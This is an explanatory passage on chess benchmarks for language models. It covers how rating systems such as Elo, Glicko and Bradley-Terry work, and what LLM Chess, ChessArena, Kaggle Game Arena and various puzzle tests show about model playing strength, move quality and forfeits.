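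ChessArena does not let the RD fall below 50, so that ratings can keep changing. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, therefore has the same margin of about ±98 after 182 games in one mode and 54 in another. If the games were between evenly matched players, 182 results would be enough for a margin of about ±50. At the minimum RD, Glicko also behaves much like game-by-game Elo with K = 14, so the order of the games still affects the ratings somewhat.

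### Fitting all players at once

When models play one another, there may be no opponents with known ratings. A Bradley-Terry model handles this by estimating every player's strength together from the complete set of results. Each player i has a positive strength β_i, and

```
P(i beats j) = β_i / (β_i + β_j)
```

If R_i = 400 · log10(β_i), the Bradley-Terry formula becomes the Elo formula. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) proposes the joint name "Bradley-Terry-Élő models", since the two make the same predictions and differ mainly in how people fit and use them. The fit is again best when each player's expected total equals its actual total, but the program now has to solve these equations for all players at once.

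Suppose A beats B in seven games out of ten, B beats C in six out of ten, and A and C never meet. The fit puts A 147 points above B and B 70 points above C, which predicts that A would score about 78% against C. If A then scored only 60% against C, the program would adjust all three ratings to match all the results as closely as possible. The order of the games has no effect, because the program uses them all together.

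The standard model doesn't allow for draws. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) counts each draw as half a win for each side. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models by people's votes on their answers to scientific questions, enters every vote twice and turns each tie into one win for each side. Both methods give the same ratings, but a program that treated the duplicated votes as separate would underestimate the error in the ratings. *SciArena* estimates this error by bootstrapping.

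A Bradley-Terry fit also requires fixing one rating or the average, as on any Elo scale, and results that connect the players in both directions. If the players can be split into two groups and one group wins every game against the other, the gap between the groups has no finite estimate, just like the rating of a player with a perfect record.

### Why ratings from separate pools don't compare

If two pools of players have no opponents in common, their ratings can't be compared from game results alone. A model rated 1500 in one pool could be stronger than, weaker than, or equal to a model rated 1000 in the other.

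The random player is rated −122 in LLM Chess and 1524 in ChessArena. Subtracting 1,646 from every ChessArena rating would convert it to the LLM Chess scale only if the two scales had the same spacing, and they apparently don't. o3 at low effort is 880 points above the random player in LLM Chess, while o3 is only 424 points above it in ChessArena. The reasoning effort and the harness may differ, which could account for part of this discrepancy.

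The opponents probably account for more. Liu and colleagues found that some models did worse than the random player, mainly because they forfeited games. The random player never makes an illegal move, so it gains points when its opponents forfeit, even though it plays badly. ChessArena ratings are also far from a human scale. Maia-1100 is rated 620 points higher there than on Lichess, where its rating is roughly 1600. Lowering all ChessArena ratings by 620 to correct this would put the random player at about 900, which is far too high for a program that picks its moves at random.

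A common opponent can also be a poor link when it is much weaker than the models. On the LLM Chess leaderboard, Kolasani and colleagues mix games against Dragon with games against the random player, whose own rating comes from games against Dragon. Seven models in the original results played both opponents. Before any colour correction, six of them get a lower rating through the random player than through Dragon, by about 70 to 280 points. For example, o3 at low effort gets 446 through the random player and 723 through Dragon. The margins of error are wide, but the direction is consistent enough to suggest that models rated only through the random player tend to come out too low. Saplin's *Can LLMs Play Chess?* describes the leaderboard's ratings as extrapolations to Chess.com's pool. The rating of a model that has played only the random player therefore depends on three links, from the model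 to the random player, from the random player to Dragon, and from Dragon to Chess.com's pool, and each adds its own error.

The sound way to compare players' ratings is to have all the players face the same opponents under the same conditions. Acher and Jézéquel tested their coding agents' engines against a panel that included Rustic (rated 1820), Asymptote (rated 2150), and Stockfish at three skill levels. Every engine had the same time limit and played from the same 20 opening positions. To join two existing rating pools, a tester needs at least two common opponents of clearly different strength. With only one, the tester can measure how far apart the scales are, but not whether a gap of 100 points means the same thing on both.

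## What have full-game chess benchmarks found?

Three benchmarks have tested a wide range of language models in full games of chess. In LLM Chess, models play against an opponent that moves at random and against the chess engine Dragon. In ChessArena and Kaggle Game Arena, models mostly play one another. Google DeepMind launched Kaggle Game Arena with the data-science site Kaggle. Nearly all the detailed results are for models released between 2023 and 2025, so they are out of date, although the benchmark designs are still in use.

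### LLM Chess: beating a player that moves at random

Kolasani and colleagues published their results in December 2025, on models released by the spring of that year. Before playing an engine, each model plays 30 games as Black against the random player. This first stage is a cheap way to find out whether the model can finish a game. An average game cost about 53 cents with OpenAI's o4-mini at low reasoning effort and more than $22 with the older o1-preview.

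In a benchmark by Kolasani and colleagues, most models won almost no games. Among the 44 models that scored any points, the 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the other 29 won 0.7%. Forfeits for illegal moves or unreadable answers, which the paper calls instruction errors, ended 24.4% of the reasoning models' games and 71.9% of the others'.

These averages overstate how well both groups played, because they leave out 35 more models that lost every game by forfeit. At least four of the 35 were reasoning models: QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Including those four lowers the reasoning models' win rate to about 36% and raises their forfeit rate to about 40%, but the gap between the groups is still very large.

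Kolasani and colleagues played extra games with some models. The counts below follow from their percentages, and the score treats a draw as half a win:

| Model | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost by checkmate | Lost by forfeit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium effort) | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| o3 (low effort) | 41 | 38 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| Grok 3 Mini (high effort) | 44 | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 86% |
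| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 33 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 10 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 60 | 0 | 58 | 2 | 0 | 48% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 71 | 3 | 62 | 6 | 0 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 1 | 68 | 10 | 1 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 32% |

The score can be a poor measure of chess ability. Qwen2.5-Max ranks above DeepSeek-R1 although it never won a game. Qwen2.5-Max followed the instructions reliably and shuffled its pieces until the harness declared a draw after 100 moves. DeepSeek-R1 won seven and drew six of the 13 games it didn't forfeit, but its 18 forfeits lowered its score to 32%.

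Against a random player, GPT-4.1 won one game and lost ten by checkmate, even though it could get a list of legal moves at any time. A second random player would win about as often as it lost, apart from White's small advantage. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split, so GPT-4.1 was probably worse than random at finishing games.

### LLM Chess: Dragon and the value of more reasoning

Only a few of the strongest reasoning models went on to play Dragon. o3 at low effort achieved the highest rating, 758, compared with an average of 611 on Chess.com. That rating depends on Dragon's rating labels, which may be too high, so o3 may not have played better than the average Chess.com member.

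Kolasani and colleagues state that the strongest model in their study peaked at a Dragon rating of about 758, but that rating is for o3 at its lowest effort setting. At medium effort, o3 won all 48 games against the random player, and the paper gives no Dragon rating for that setting, so 758 is not an upper limit on o3's rating.

The models tested at several settings show how much effort matters. The ratings here apply the benchmark's own method, including the correction for always playing Black, to its published scores against Dragon:

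| Model | Effort | Tokens per move | Score against the random player | Rating from games against Dragon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Low | 670 | 38% | −85 |
| o3-mini | Medium | 2,338 | 67% | 211 |
| o3-mini | High | – | – | 439 |
| o4-mini | Low | 680 | 71% | 140 |
| o4-mini | Medium | 2,156 | 84% | 311 |
| o4-mini | High | 5,695 | 96% | 408 |
| o3 | Low | 1,928 | 96% | 758 |
| o3 | Medium | 5,040 | 100% | – |

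These ratings have margins of error of about 65 to 190 points, so neighbouring figures may not differ. The overall rise, more than 500 points for o3-mini, is too large to be chance. But the high-effort ratings leave out games that ended in a timeout, and counting those as losses would shrink the gain at high effort.

Extra reasoning helps a given model, but it costs more and doesn't make up for using a weaker model. At high effort, o4-mini wrote about eight times as much per move as at low effort, and a game cost about five times as much. High-effort o4-mini still finished 350 points below low-effort o3, which wrote a third as much.

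#### Several calls instead of one long one

Another way to use more computation is to call a model several times and combine the answers. Kolasani and colleagues had three or five copies of o4-mini at low effort each propose a reply at every step, and o4-mini at medium effort merged the proposals. Against Dragon's lowest level, the version with three copies did a little better than o4-mini at medium effort alone, and using five copies didn't improve the result further. With around 30 games per version, each score has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so these differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

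Mixed teams did much better against the random player than DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did alone. DeepSeek-R1 scored 32% alone. A team of DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini, with another GPT-4.1 model writing the final answer, scored 63%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42% alone and 79% in a similar team.

This probably isn't a gain in chess skill. The teams had no forfeits, while DeepSeek-R1 alone forfeited more than half of its games. In the 13 games it completed, it scored 10 points, or 77%, a higher percentage than the team's. The partner seems to have helped by putting good moves into the right format.

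#### Later results

The live leaderboard covers newer models than the paper does. In September 2025, Saplin, one of the benchmark's developers, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 could beat an average Chess.com player.

### ChessArena: models against one another

Liu and colleagues released ChessArena in September 2025 and published it at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026. They tested 13 language models, mostly from 2025, and alternated colours. A model that makes an invalid move gets five retries before it forfeits. They report over 800 games, but their breakdown of how games ended covers 1,218.

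There are four modes of play. The names come from online chess, where they mostly indicate how much time players have, but ChessArena restricts what the model sees and whether it may reason in writing:

| Mode | What the model sees | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet | The position in FEN and the last ten moves | Forbidden; the harness rejects answers that contain any |
| Blitz | The same | Allowed, for models that are not reasoning models |
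| Standard | The same | Expected, for reasoning models |
| Blindfold | The whole game as a conversation, one move at a time, with no board | Allowed |

The harness may also list the legal moves. Each combination of model, mode and list has its own Glicko rating, so GPT-4.1 appears five times on the full leaderboard. These are some of the main entries:

| Player | Mode | Legal moves listed | Rating | Games |
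|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | – | No | 2220 ± 162 | 44 |
| o3 | Standard | No | 1948 ± 154 | 28 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Standard | Yes | 1830 ± 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Standard | Yes | 1819 ± 160 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | Blitz | Yes | 1776 ± 183 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Blindfold | Yes | 1699 ± 98 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | Blitz | Yes | 1686 ± 98 | 182 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Blitz | Yes | 1654 ± 98 | 74 |
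| Random player | – | Yes | 1524 ± 98 | 284 |
| Qwen3-8B | Blitz | Yes | 1335 ± 129 | 32 |

Reasoning models lead, as in LLM Chess. Their order is uncertain, because o3's margin of error overlaps with those of the next three models. o3 also had the harder task, since it played without a list of legal moves.

#### No model beat Maia-1100

Maia-1100, the network that imitates amateur players, won all 44 of its games, 40 of them by checkmate. Only seven of the language models played it, for four or eight games each. A player as good as Maia would lose four decisive games in a row about 6% of the time, so four losses are weak evidence about any one model. o3 lost all eight of its games, which would happen to an equal player only 0.4% of the time. Taken together, the 44 games leave little doubt that Maia was much stronger than the models as a group.

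#### Losing to the random player

The random player won 91 of its 284 games, drew 126 and lost 67, for a score of 54%. But 87 of its wins came from forfeits. In games that ended in checkmate, the language models won 67 and lost four. They were clearly better at chess than a player that moves at random, as long as they could keep making legal moves.

Seven entries on the main leaderboard are rated below the random player, but only three by more than the combined margins of error: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-235B in Bullet mode, and Seed-Coder-8B, which forfeited nearly all its games after about four moves.

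Forfeits decided many of the other games too. Across all 1,218 games, 31.1% ended in a forfeit, 25.2% in checkmate, and the rest in draws, so a ChessArena rating depends at least as much on avoiding forfeits as on giving checkmate.

#### A small model trained on the arena's games

Liu and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to play better. They first trained it on about 12,000 examples of chess conversation and board exercises, then on about 21,000 answers from stronger models, each ending in one of Stockfish's three best moves. Finally, they gave it 56,000 positions and rewarded its answers with 0.1 for the right format, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.6 for one of the three best moves.

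The resulting model, Qwen3-8B-Chess, is rated 1776, compared with 1335 for the original. It won seven games and drew nine without a loss, which put it level with much larger reasoning models. However, it relied heavily on the list of legal moves. Without the list, its rating was 1472, and all 16 of its games ended in a forfeit by one side or the other.

### Kaggle Game Arena: an exhibition and a leaderboard

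Kaggle Game Arena opened in August 2025 with eight models from six companies: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, o3 and o4-mini, Claude 4 Opus, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. It held two competitions, and the press mostly covered the smaller one.

The Kaggle Game Arena AI exhibition tournament was a three-day knockout, with seeding from preliminary test matches, according to *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025). Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* reports that each match had up to four games and that the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced. o3 beat Grok 4 in the final.

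The standard of play was low. McShane (2025), in *LLM chess*, a chess column in *The Spectator*, annotates a game from the final. Both models followed a well-known opening for ten moves. On move 12, o3 moved a bishop and left its queen open to capture, and a few moves later Grok put its queen where a knight could attack it and the king at once. McShane calls the play woeful but also a huge step forward from a couple of years earlier, since most games at least ended in checkmate instead of disqualification for illegal moves.

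The official ranking comes from the other competition, in which every model plays every other. Before the event, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred matches between each pair. A later statement from the organisers, quoted in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025), gives the number as 40 or more. The models received only text and had no tools or move validation, so they had to work out which moves were legal. A model could lose the game by making illegal moves, and *AutoHarness* reports that most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses happened this way.

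o3 came first here as well, with an estimated human rating of 1686, and Grok 4 was second with 1395. The figure for o3 is more than 900 points above its rating in LLM Chess, where it ran at low effort, faced different opponents and got its rating from a different scale.

#### Why the knockout says little about rank

Chance has a large influence on a match of four games. Suppose the best of eight models is 100 rating points stronger than each of the others. It then expects to score 0.64 per game. Leave out draws, and let one extra game settle a 2–2 tie:

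```
wins 3 or 4 of the 4 games:  4 × 0.64³ × 0.36 + 0.64⁴  ≈ 0.55
ties 2–2:                    6 × 0.64² × 0.36²         ≈ 0.32
wins the match:              0.55 + 0.32 × 0.64        ≈ 0.75
wins three matches in a row: 0.75³                     ≈ 0.42
```

The best model would win the tournament less than half the time. The places below first are even less informative, because the second-best model may play the best one in the first round and be eliminated.

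The competition behind the leaderboard is much better at detecting a 100-point lead, because each model plays 280 games, 40 against each of seven opponents, compared with at most 12 in the knockout before any tie-breaks. With 280 games, the margin of error on that lead would be about ±42 points. o3 finished first and Grok 4 second in both competitions. If the ratings are right, o3 was nearly 300 points stronger than Grok 4, and a gap that large usually shows even in a short match.

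#### The February 2026 update

Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the two highest chess ratings on the updated leaderboard, well ahead of the previous year's Gemini 2.5 models. These results call for some caution because Kelly works at Google DeepMind, which makes the leading models and helped create the test. However, Google has published the harness, so outsiders can check how the games work. Google has since released Gemini 4, so the February standings no longer show which model is strongest.

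The same update added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify who is secretly working against them. Kelly says these games were added because everything in chess is visible, while decisions outside games usually rest on incomplete information.

### What each kind of opponent can reveal

Games against the random player are best suited to testing only whether a model can play a whole game without forfeiting and whether it can turn a huge advantage into checkmate. Many models from 2024 could do neither. Once a model can do both, these games give almost no further information. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1000 on the LLM Chess scale would score 99.8% against the random player, and one rated 2000 would score 99.9995%. Distinguishing the two would take an impractical number of games.

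An engine can distinguish between strong models because testers can set it to a level that such a model beats about half the time. If testers keep the engine's version and settings fixed, a model released in 2027 could play the same Dragon levels that o3 played in 2025, and the two scores would be directly comparable. The weak points are the engine's rating label and its unusual style of play, which may suit some models better than others.

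Games between models show whether one model is better than another, which is what most leaderboard readers want to know. They also remove the need for an engine that plays at the right level. But the results depend on which other models are in the pool. In ChessArena, o3 in Blindfold mode won all 16 of its games, 15 of them by forfeit. Its rating is only 1636, more than 300 points below that of o3 in Standard mode, even though o3 lost 13 of its 28 games in that mode. The perfect record mostly reflects weak opposition, so it gives little idea of how well o3 plays without seeing the board.

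Forfeits create another problem when models play each other. A forfeit against an engine affects only the model's own score, but a forfeit against another model also gives the opponent a point it may not have earned on the board. GPT-4.1 in Blitz mode without a list of legal moves won 67 games, 53 of them because the opponent forfeited. A leaderboard that reports checkmate and forfeit wins separately shows how much of a rating comes from each.

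ChessArena's pool also includes two fixed players, Maia-1100 and the random player, to which other players can be compared over time. Maia-1100 won every game and the random player won mostly by forfeit, so neither is much use as an anchor. An engine set to two or three intermediate levels would work better.

### Can a chess benchmark stop being useful?

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Many tests with fixed questions have saturated, but several developers of chess benchmarks argue that theirs will not. Kolasani and colleagues write that LLM Chess avoids saturation because testers can always choose a stronger opponent. Google makes a similar argument for games between models, which get harder as the opponents improve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called Game Arena "evergreen" in a post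 that *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* reproduces.

Chess can remain a hard test for language models. The published LLM Chess results stop at level 10 of the Dragon engine, a nominal Elo rating of 1375, where o3 scored only 3%. Dragon's highest level below full strength has a nominal rating of 3125. Full-strength Stockfish is stronger than any human, so a language model would have to surpass every human player before testers ran out of stronger opponents.

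Yet the first stage of LLM Chess saturated within about a year. Kolasani and colleagues explain in the project's documentation that they added Dragon because reasoning models had saturated the games against the random player by 2025. A model that wins every game has no finite rating, so the *LLM Chess Leaderboard* leaves the rating blank if there are no other results to use. The developers can replace the opponent, but each one eventually stops distinguishing between strong models.

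Changing the opponent makes it harder to track progress over time. A score of 48% against the random player in 2024 can't be compared directly with a rating of 758 against Dragon in 2025. Converting one into the other requires a link between the scales, and the random player is a poor link. Testers can measure improvement directly if they always play a new model against an opponent at a level the previous best model also faced.

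Games between models also avoid a ceiling, but they can hide progress altogether. If every model in the pool improved by 300 points, the differences between them would stay the same, and so would their ratings. The improvement would be visible only if older models or fixed engines remained in the pool. Kelly's comparison of Gemini 3 with Gemini 2.5 uses an older model in this way.

LLM Chess is also meant to test whether a model can follow a simple procedure for hundreds of steps. Stronger opponents don't make the procedure harder to follow. By the spring of 2025, o3, o4-mini, o1 and Grok 3 Mini had no forfeits against the random player, so the first stage could no longer measure how well models like these follow instructions. To keep measuring this, testers would need to make the procedure more demanding, for example by removing the list of legal moves.

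## What do move quality and puzzle scores add?

A 40-move game gives a tester one result but 40 decisions by each player, and an engine can grade each one. Thirty such games yield 30 results and about 1,200 graded moves per player. Moves from the same game aren't independent, so they carry less information than 1,200 independent moves would, but still much more than 30 results. A tester can also give the model single positions and ask for a move in each. Both kinds of score help locate a model's weaknesses, but they don't convert into a playing rating.

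### From centipawns to blunders

Average centipawn loss is the simplest measure. For each move, the engine compares its evaluation of the best move with its evaluation of the move played, and the average runs over all *n* of the player's moves:

```
average centipawn loss = (1/n) · Σ (evaluation of best move − evaluation of move played)
```

A player who loses 0, 20 and 100 centipawns on three moves averages 40. The trouble, as Lichess explains, is that a loss of 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an equal position but hardly matters when the game is already won or lost. The site therefore converts evaluations into a chance of winning:

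```
Win% = 50 + 50 · ( 2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · cp)) − 1 )
```

Here cp is the evaluation in centipawns from the player's side. The same loss of 100 centipawns now costs less and less as the player's advantage grows:

| Evaluation before and after | Win% before | Win% after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → −100 | 50.0 | 40.9 | 9.1 |
| +300 → +200 | 75.1 | 67.6 | 7.5 |
| +600 → +500 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 3.8 |
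| +1000 → +900 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 1.1 |

In LLM Chess, Kolasani and colleagues label a move an inaccuracy if it loses at least 10 points of Win%, a mistake if it loses at least 20, and a blunder if it loses at least 30. From an equal position, these cut-offs correspond to losses of about 110, 230 and 377 centipawns. From +600 centipawns, a move must lose nearly five pawns' worth of advantage to count as a blunder.

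The cut-offs come from Lichess's code, but they don't fit the site's example. In that example, losing 300 centipawns from an equal position lowers Win% by 25 points, which is only a mistake under these cut-offs. Lichess probably applies its cut-offs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to the expression in the outer brackets, which runs from −1 to 1. In that case they equal 5, 10 and 15 points of Win%, and the labels in LLM Chess are twice as lenient as those Lichess users see.

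### Move quality in LLM Chess

These are the shares of moves with each label in games against the random player:

| Label | GPT-4.1 mini | o4-mini (low effort) | o4-mini (medium effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's best move | 4.1% | 10.8% | 19.5% |
| Inaccuracy | 13.4% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Mistake | 8.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Blunder | 31.3% | 11.2% | 4.2% |

A player choosing at random among 30 legal moves would find the best one 3.3% of the time, so GPT-4.1 mini was barely better than chance. The two effort settings of o4-mini also differ more clearly on this measure than in their game scores, which were 71% and 84%.

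Better move quality doesn't always improve results, however. When Kolasani and colleagues added the earlier moves to the prompt, the blunder rate of o4-mini at low effort fell from 11.2% to 1.6%, but its score rose only from 73% to 77%, well within the margin of error for 30 games. Blundering less helped little because the model dropped points mainly by failing to finish won games. In a longer run of 74 games without the history, it lost only once but drew 41 games, 13 by stalemate and 21 by reaching the move limit.

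### What distorts an average over moves

Move-quality grades depend on the engine's settings. In LLM Chess, Stockfish 17 searches to a depth of 20 plies. If the refutation of a move lies beyond that depth, the engine may grade the move as good even though a deeper search would show that it is a blunder.

The centipawn isn't a fixed unit either. A user in the Lichess forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* notes that Stockfish's own scale is much steeper than Lichess's. Stockfish wins half its games from +100 and draws nearly all the rest, so that lead is worth an expected score of about 75% on its scale. The Lichess formula, which is based on games between people, gives 59%. Neither scale describes a language model that blunders on every third move and could easily lose from +600. Blunder rates can therefore be compared only between players graded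 by the same engine version, at the same depth and with the same formula.

A forced mate has no centipawn value, so one has to be assigned. Kolasani and colleagues count every forced mate as 1,000 centipawns, however many moves it takes. A model that misses mate in one but stays far ahead therefore loses almost nothing. The fixed value can also penalise good play, because other evaluations can exceed 1,000. A player who goes from +1500 to a forced mate appears to lose 500 centipawns, or 2 points of Win%.

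Move grades can also overrate play in won positions, because many moves keep a large advantage. A model with an extra queen can shuffle its pieces and still get good grades. In a forum discussion of the Lichess method, Fulvio objects that a player can lose a piece in a winning position and still get an accuracy of 100% if the opponent errs on the next move. In reply, Ferdy (2023), in *Calculating accuracy*, suggests dividing the loss in win probability by the probability before the move. This doesn't help much, because it mainly makes errors in level and bad positions look worse. The 3.8 points lost from +600 become 4.2%, while the 9.1 points lost from an equal position become 18.2%.

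An engine can't grade an illegal move, because it leads to no new position, so an average over legal moves leaves it out. In ChessArena's Blindfold mode, GPT-4.1 chose one of Stockfish's three best moves 62.2% of the time without a list of legal moves and 51.4% of the time with one. Yet without the list it lost all eight of its games, and its rating was 1237 instead of 1699. Liu and colleagues evidently calculated these percentages from legal moves only, since some models have a higher share of top moves than of legal ones. As a share of all attempts, GPT-4.1 did better with the list, finding a top move about 49% of the time, compared with 39% without it.

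The opponent matters too, because it helps determine which positions arise. A random player leaves pieces where the model can take them without losing anything in return, while a strong opponent creates positions that are harder to play. *Accuracy And Ratings On Chess.com*, a blog post, estimates a person's rating in rapid games by subtracting 64 from their Chess.com accuracy score and multiplying by 100, so an accuracy of 80 gives an estimated rating of 1600. The estimate is about 100 points too high for people who mostly play weaker opponents and about 100 too low for those who mostly play much stronger ones. The mismatch between a reasoning model and the random player is far larger than most people encounter on Chess.com.

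Even the random player's score depends on the positions. In its ChessArena games, 40.3% of its moves were among Stockfish's top three, compared with 14.8% on a fixed set of test positions. Many of its games reached the move limit, and late in such a game a side may have only a king with five legal moves, three of which count as top moves.

### Tests with single positions

Testing every model on the same fixed set of positions removes the opponent's influence. Liu and colleagues added three such tests to ChessArena.

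In the legal-move task, the model receives a position in FEN and the name of a square, and must identify the piece there and list all its legal moves. In 56 of the 200 questions, the square is empty or holds a piece of the side not to move, so the correct answer is that there are no legal moves. Precision is the share of listed moves that are legal, and recall is the share of legal moves that the model lists. o3 scored 98.5% on both, GPT-4.1 scored 89.3% on precision and 92.1% on recall, and the small Qwen3-8B scored 14.1% and 18.8%. Even a fairly low error rate adds up over a game. If errors were independent, a model with a 90% chance of being right about each piece would be right about ten out of ten only 35% of the time.

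The move-selection task asks for a move in 1,000 positions from ChessArena games. Its main score is the Move Advantage Rate (MAR), which compares the chosen move with the average legal move:

```
MAR = (1/N) · Σ (Q − A) / A
```

N is the number of positions, Q is Stockfish's estimated win rate for the chosen move, and A is the average win rate of all legal moves in that position. Suppose a position has four legal moves with win rates of 60%, 40%, 20% and 0%. The average is 30%, so the best move scores +100% and the worst −100%. An illegal move also scores −100%, because the test sets its win rate to zero. A random player should average 0, and the measured average was −1.1%.

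Dividing by the average gives some positions much more weight than others. If one move keeps a draw-like 50% chance of winning and the 24 others leave a 2% chance, finding the right one scores +1,176%. In an easily won position where the average move wins 95% of the time, a perfect move scores only about +5%. A high MAR may therefore come from a small number of positions where only one move avoided a likely loss.

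The third test uses 1,008 puzzles from Lichess. A model must find every move of the solution to solve a puzzle, which magnifies differences between models. A model that finds 80% of the moves would solve about half of the puzzles that need three moves, while one that finds 50% would solve an eighth.

#### Puzzles made for the test

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 positions that don't appear in any other source. A program plays the first six moves for each side at random, and Stockfish then continues at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish then searches the game for positions with a single best move that the weaker player missed. The program discards positions where the best move simply captures an undefended or more valuable piece. Producing one usable position takes about five games. The model gets the FEN and submits one move, which counts only if it matches the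 answer exactly.

When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best model scored below 40%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64.0%, the highest of 55 results according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). With only 100 puzzles, that score has a margin of error of about ±9 points. It also comes from the first version of the test, and scores on the second version, which Epoch AI released in October 2026, are similar but not exactly comparable. Epoch AI changed the test partly because several configurations of Claude models had often used up their token allowance without submitting a move. In the new version, the harness prompts the model to continue and requires an immediate answer if the allowance runs out.

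Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles:

| Player's rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% |
| 2265 | 50% |
| 2035 | 75% |
| 2000 (online rating) | 40% |
| 1700 | 47% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score falls within this range, but that doesn't mean it plays at a rating of about 2100. The player rated 2035 solved five more puzzles than the one rated 2265, so even among people the score is a poor guide to playing strength, at least with 20 puzzles each. The puzzles given to people were also harder than the full set, since models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on them.

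#### Questions about more than the best move

Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *CHESSQA*, test a wider range of chess knowledge with 3,500 questions:

| Category | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | List legal moves, identify checks, or give the position after up to 15 moves |
| Motifs | 600 | Find patterns such as pins and forks |
| Short Tactics | 900 | Find the first move of a Lichess puzzle |
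| Position Judgment | 500 | Choose Stockfish's evaluation from five options |
| Semantic | 400 | Choose the one correct comment on a move from four |

GPT-5 with reasoning enabled had the best overall score, 79.3%. It scored 97% on the structural questions but only 40% on position judgment, where guessing would score 20%. The answer options in that category are two pawns apart, and every position's evaluation is within half a pawn of one of them, so GPT-5's wrong answers were seldom close to correct. Short Tactics was the hardest category, with an average score of 17.4% across 23 runs with 15 models.

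Such a breakdown can show why a model plays badly. For example, when Wen and colleagues added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 24.1% to 31.0% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 14.5% to 23.5%. Some of the models' errors must have come from misreading the FEN. GPT-5 also sometimes misread positions, and sometimes analysed a position correctly but then gave the wrong move.

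### Do the best puzzle solvers also win more games?

ChessArena has all three kinds of score for the same players. In this table, o3 and Maia-1100 have no list of legal moves, and the others do:

| Player | Rating from games | Move Advantage Rate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | 2220 | +107.6% | 74.6% |
| o3 | 1948 | +80.2% | 58.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 1830 | +53.7% | 11.2% |
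| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1819 | +46.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 1776 | +41.1% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1686 | +20.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1654 | +25.6% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1587 | +34.7% | 8.4% |
| Random player | 1524 | −1.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1483 | +29.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1335 | +1.8% | 1.4% |

The top five models rank in the same order by rating and by MAR, which is good evidence that models that choose better single moves also win more games. The result for Qwen3-8B-Chess is less reliable than the others because Liu and colleagues used its own answers to balance the difficulty of the 1,000 positions.

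Among lower-ranked models, move quality and puzzle scores no longer match the rating order. Qwen3-235B chose better moves than GPT-4.1 and solved more puzzles, but its rating is about 200 points lower and even below the random player's. It lost 45 of its 146 games, 18 of them by forfeit. Repeated failures to produce a legal move lose the whole game, while an illegal move in a single-position test loses only that question.

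The puzzle scores also exaggerate some gaps between models. o3 solved four times as many puzzles as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their ratings differ by only 129 points, which is less than the margin of error on either rating.

### Why a puzzle rating is not a playing rating

Lichess gives each puzzle a rating based on how people fare against it. A solver's puzzle rating is then roughly the level at which it solves half the puzzles. The results by difficulty show where that level is:

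| Rating of the puzzles | o3 | Maia-1100 |
|---|---|---|
| 200–600 | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| 600–1000 | 93.0% | 97.2% |
| 1000–1400 | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| 1400–1800 | 68.5% | 82.5% |
| 1800–2200 | 44.8% | 72.7% |
| 2200–2600 | 16.8% | 51.0% |
| 2600–3000 | 4.2% | 28.2% |

Maia-1100 reaches the halfway point at about 2400, although its playing rating on the same site is about 1600. o3 reaches it at about 1900, yet it lost all eight games against Maia.

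Kagi's *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) provides an older and more extreme example. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the right move in 50.1% of 1,000 Lichess puzzles, which Kagi, a search company, converted into an "adjusted Elo" of 1790. A player of that strength would beat the random player almost every time, but in LLM Chess the August 2024 version of GPT-4o won only one of its 59 games against the random player and lost eight. Kagi advises readers to treat the rating with caution. In its sample prompt, it also mistakenly asks for White's best move in a FEN where it is Black's turn.

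One reason for the gap is that a puzzle solver knows a single strong move exists, so it can concentrate on checks, captures and threats, and reject any line that gains nothing. In a game, the player isn't told when such a move exists. Most positions offer several reasonable moves, and a player who looks for a winning combination in every position may make a bad sacrifice. A puzzle also starts from a promising position that someone else reached, so it doesn't test whether the solver could have got there from the opening or could win the endgame that follows.

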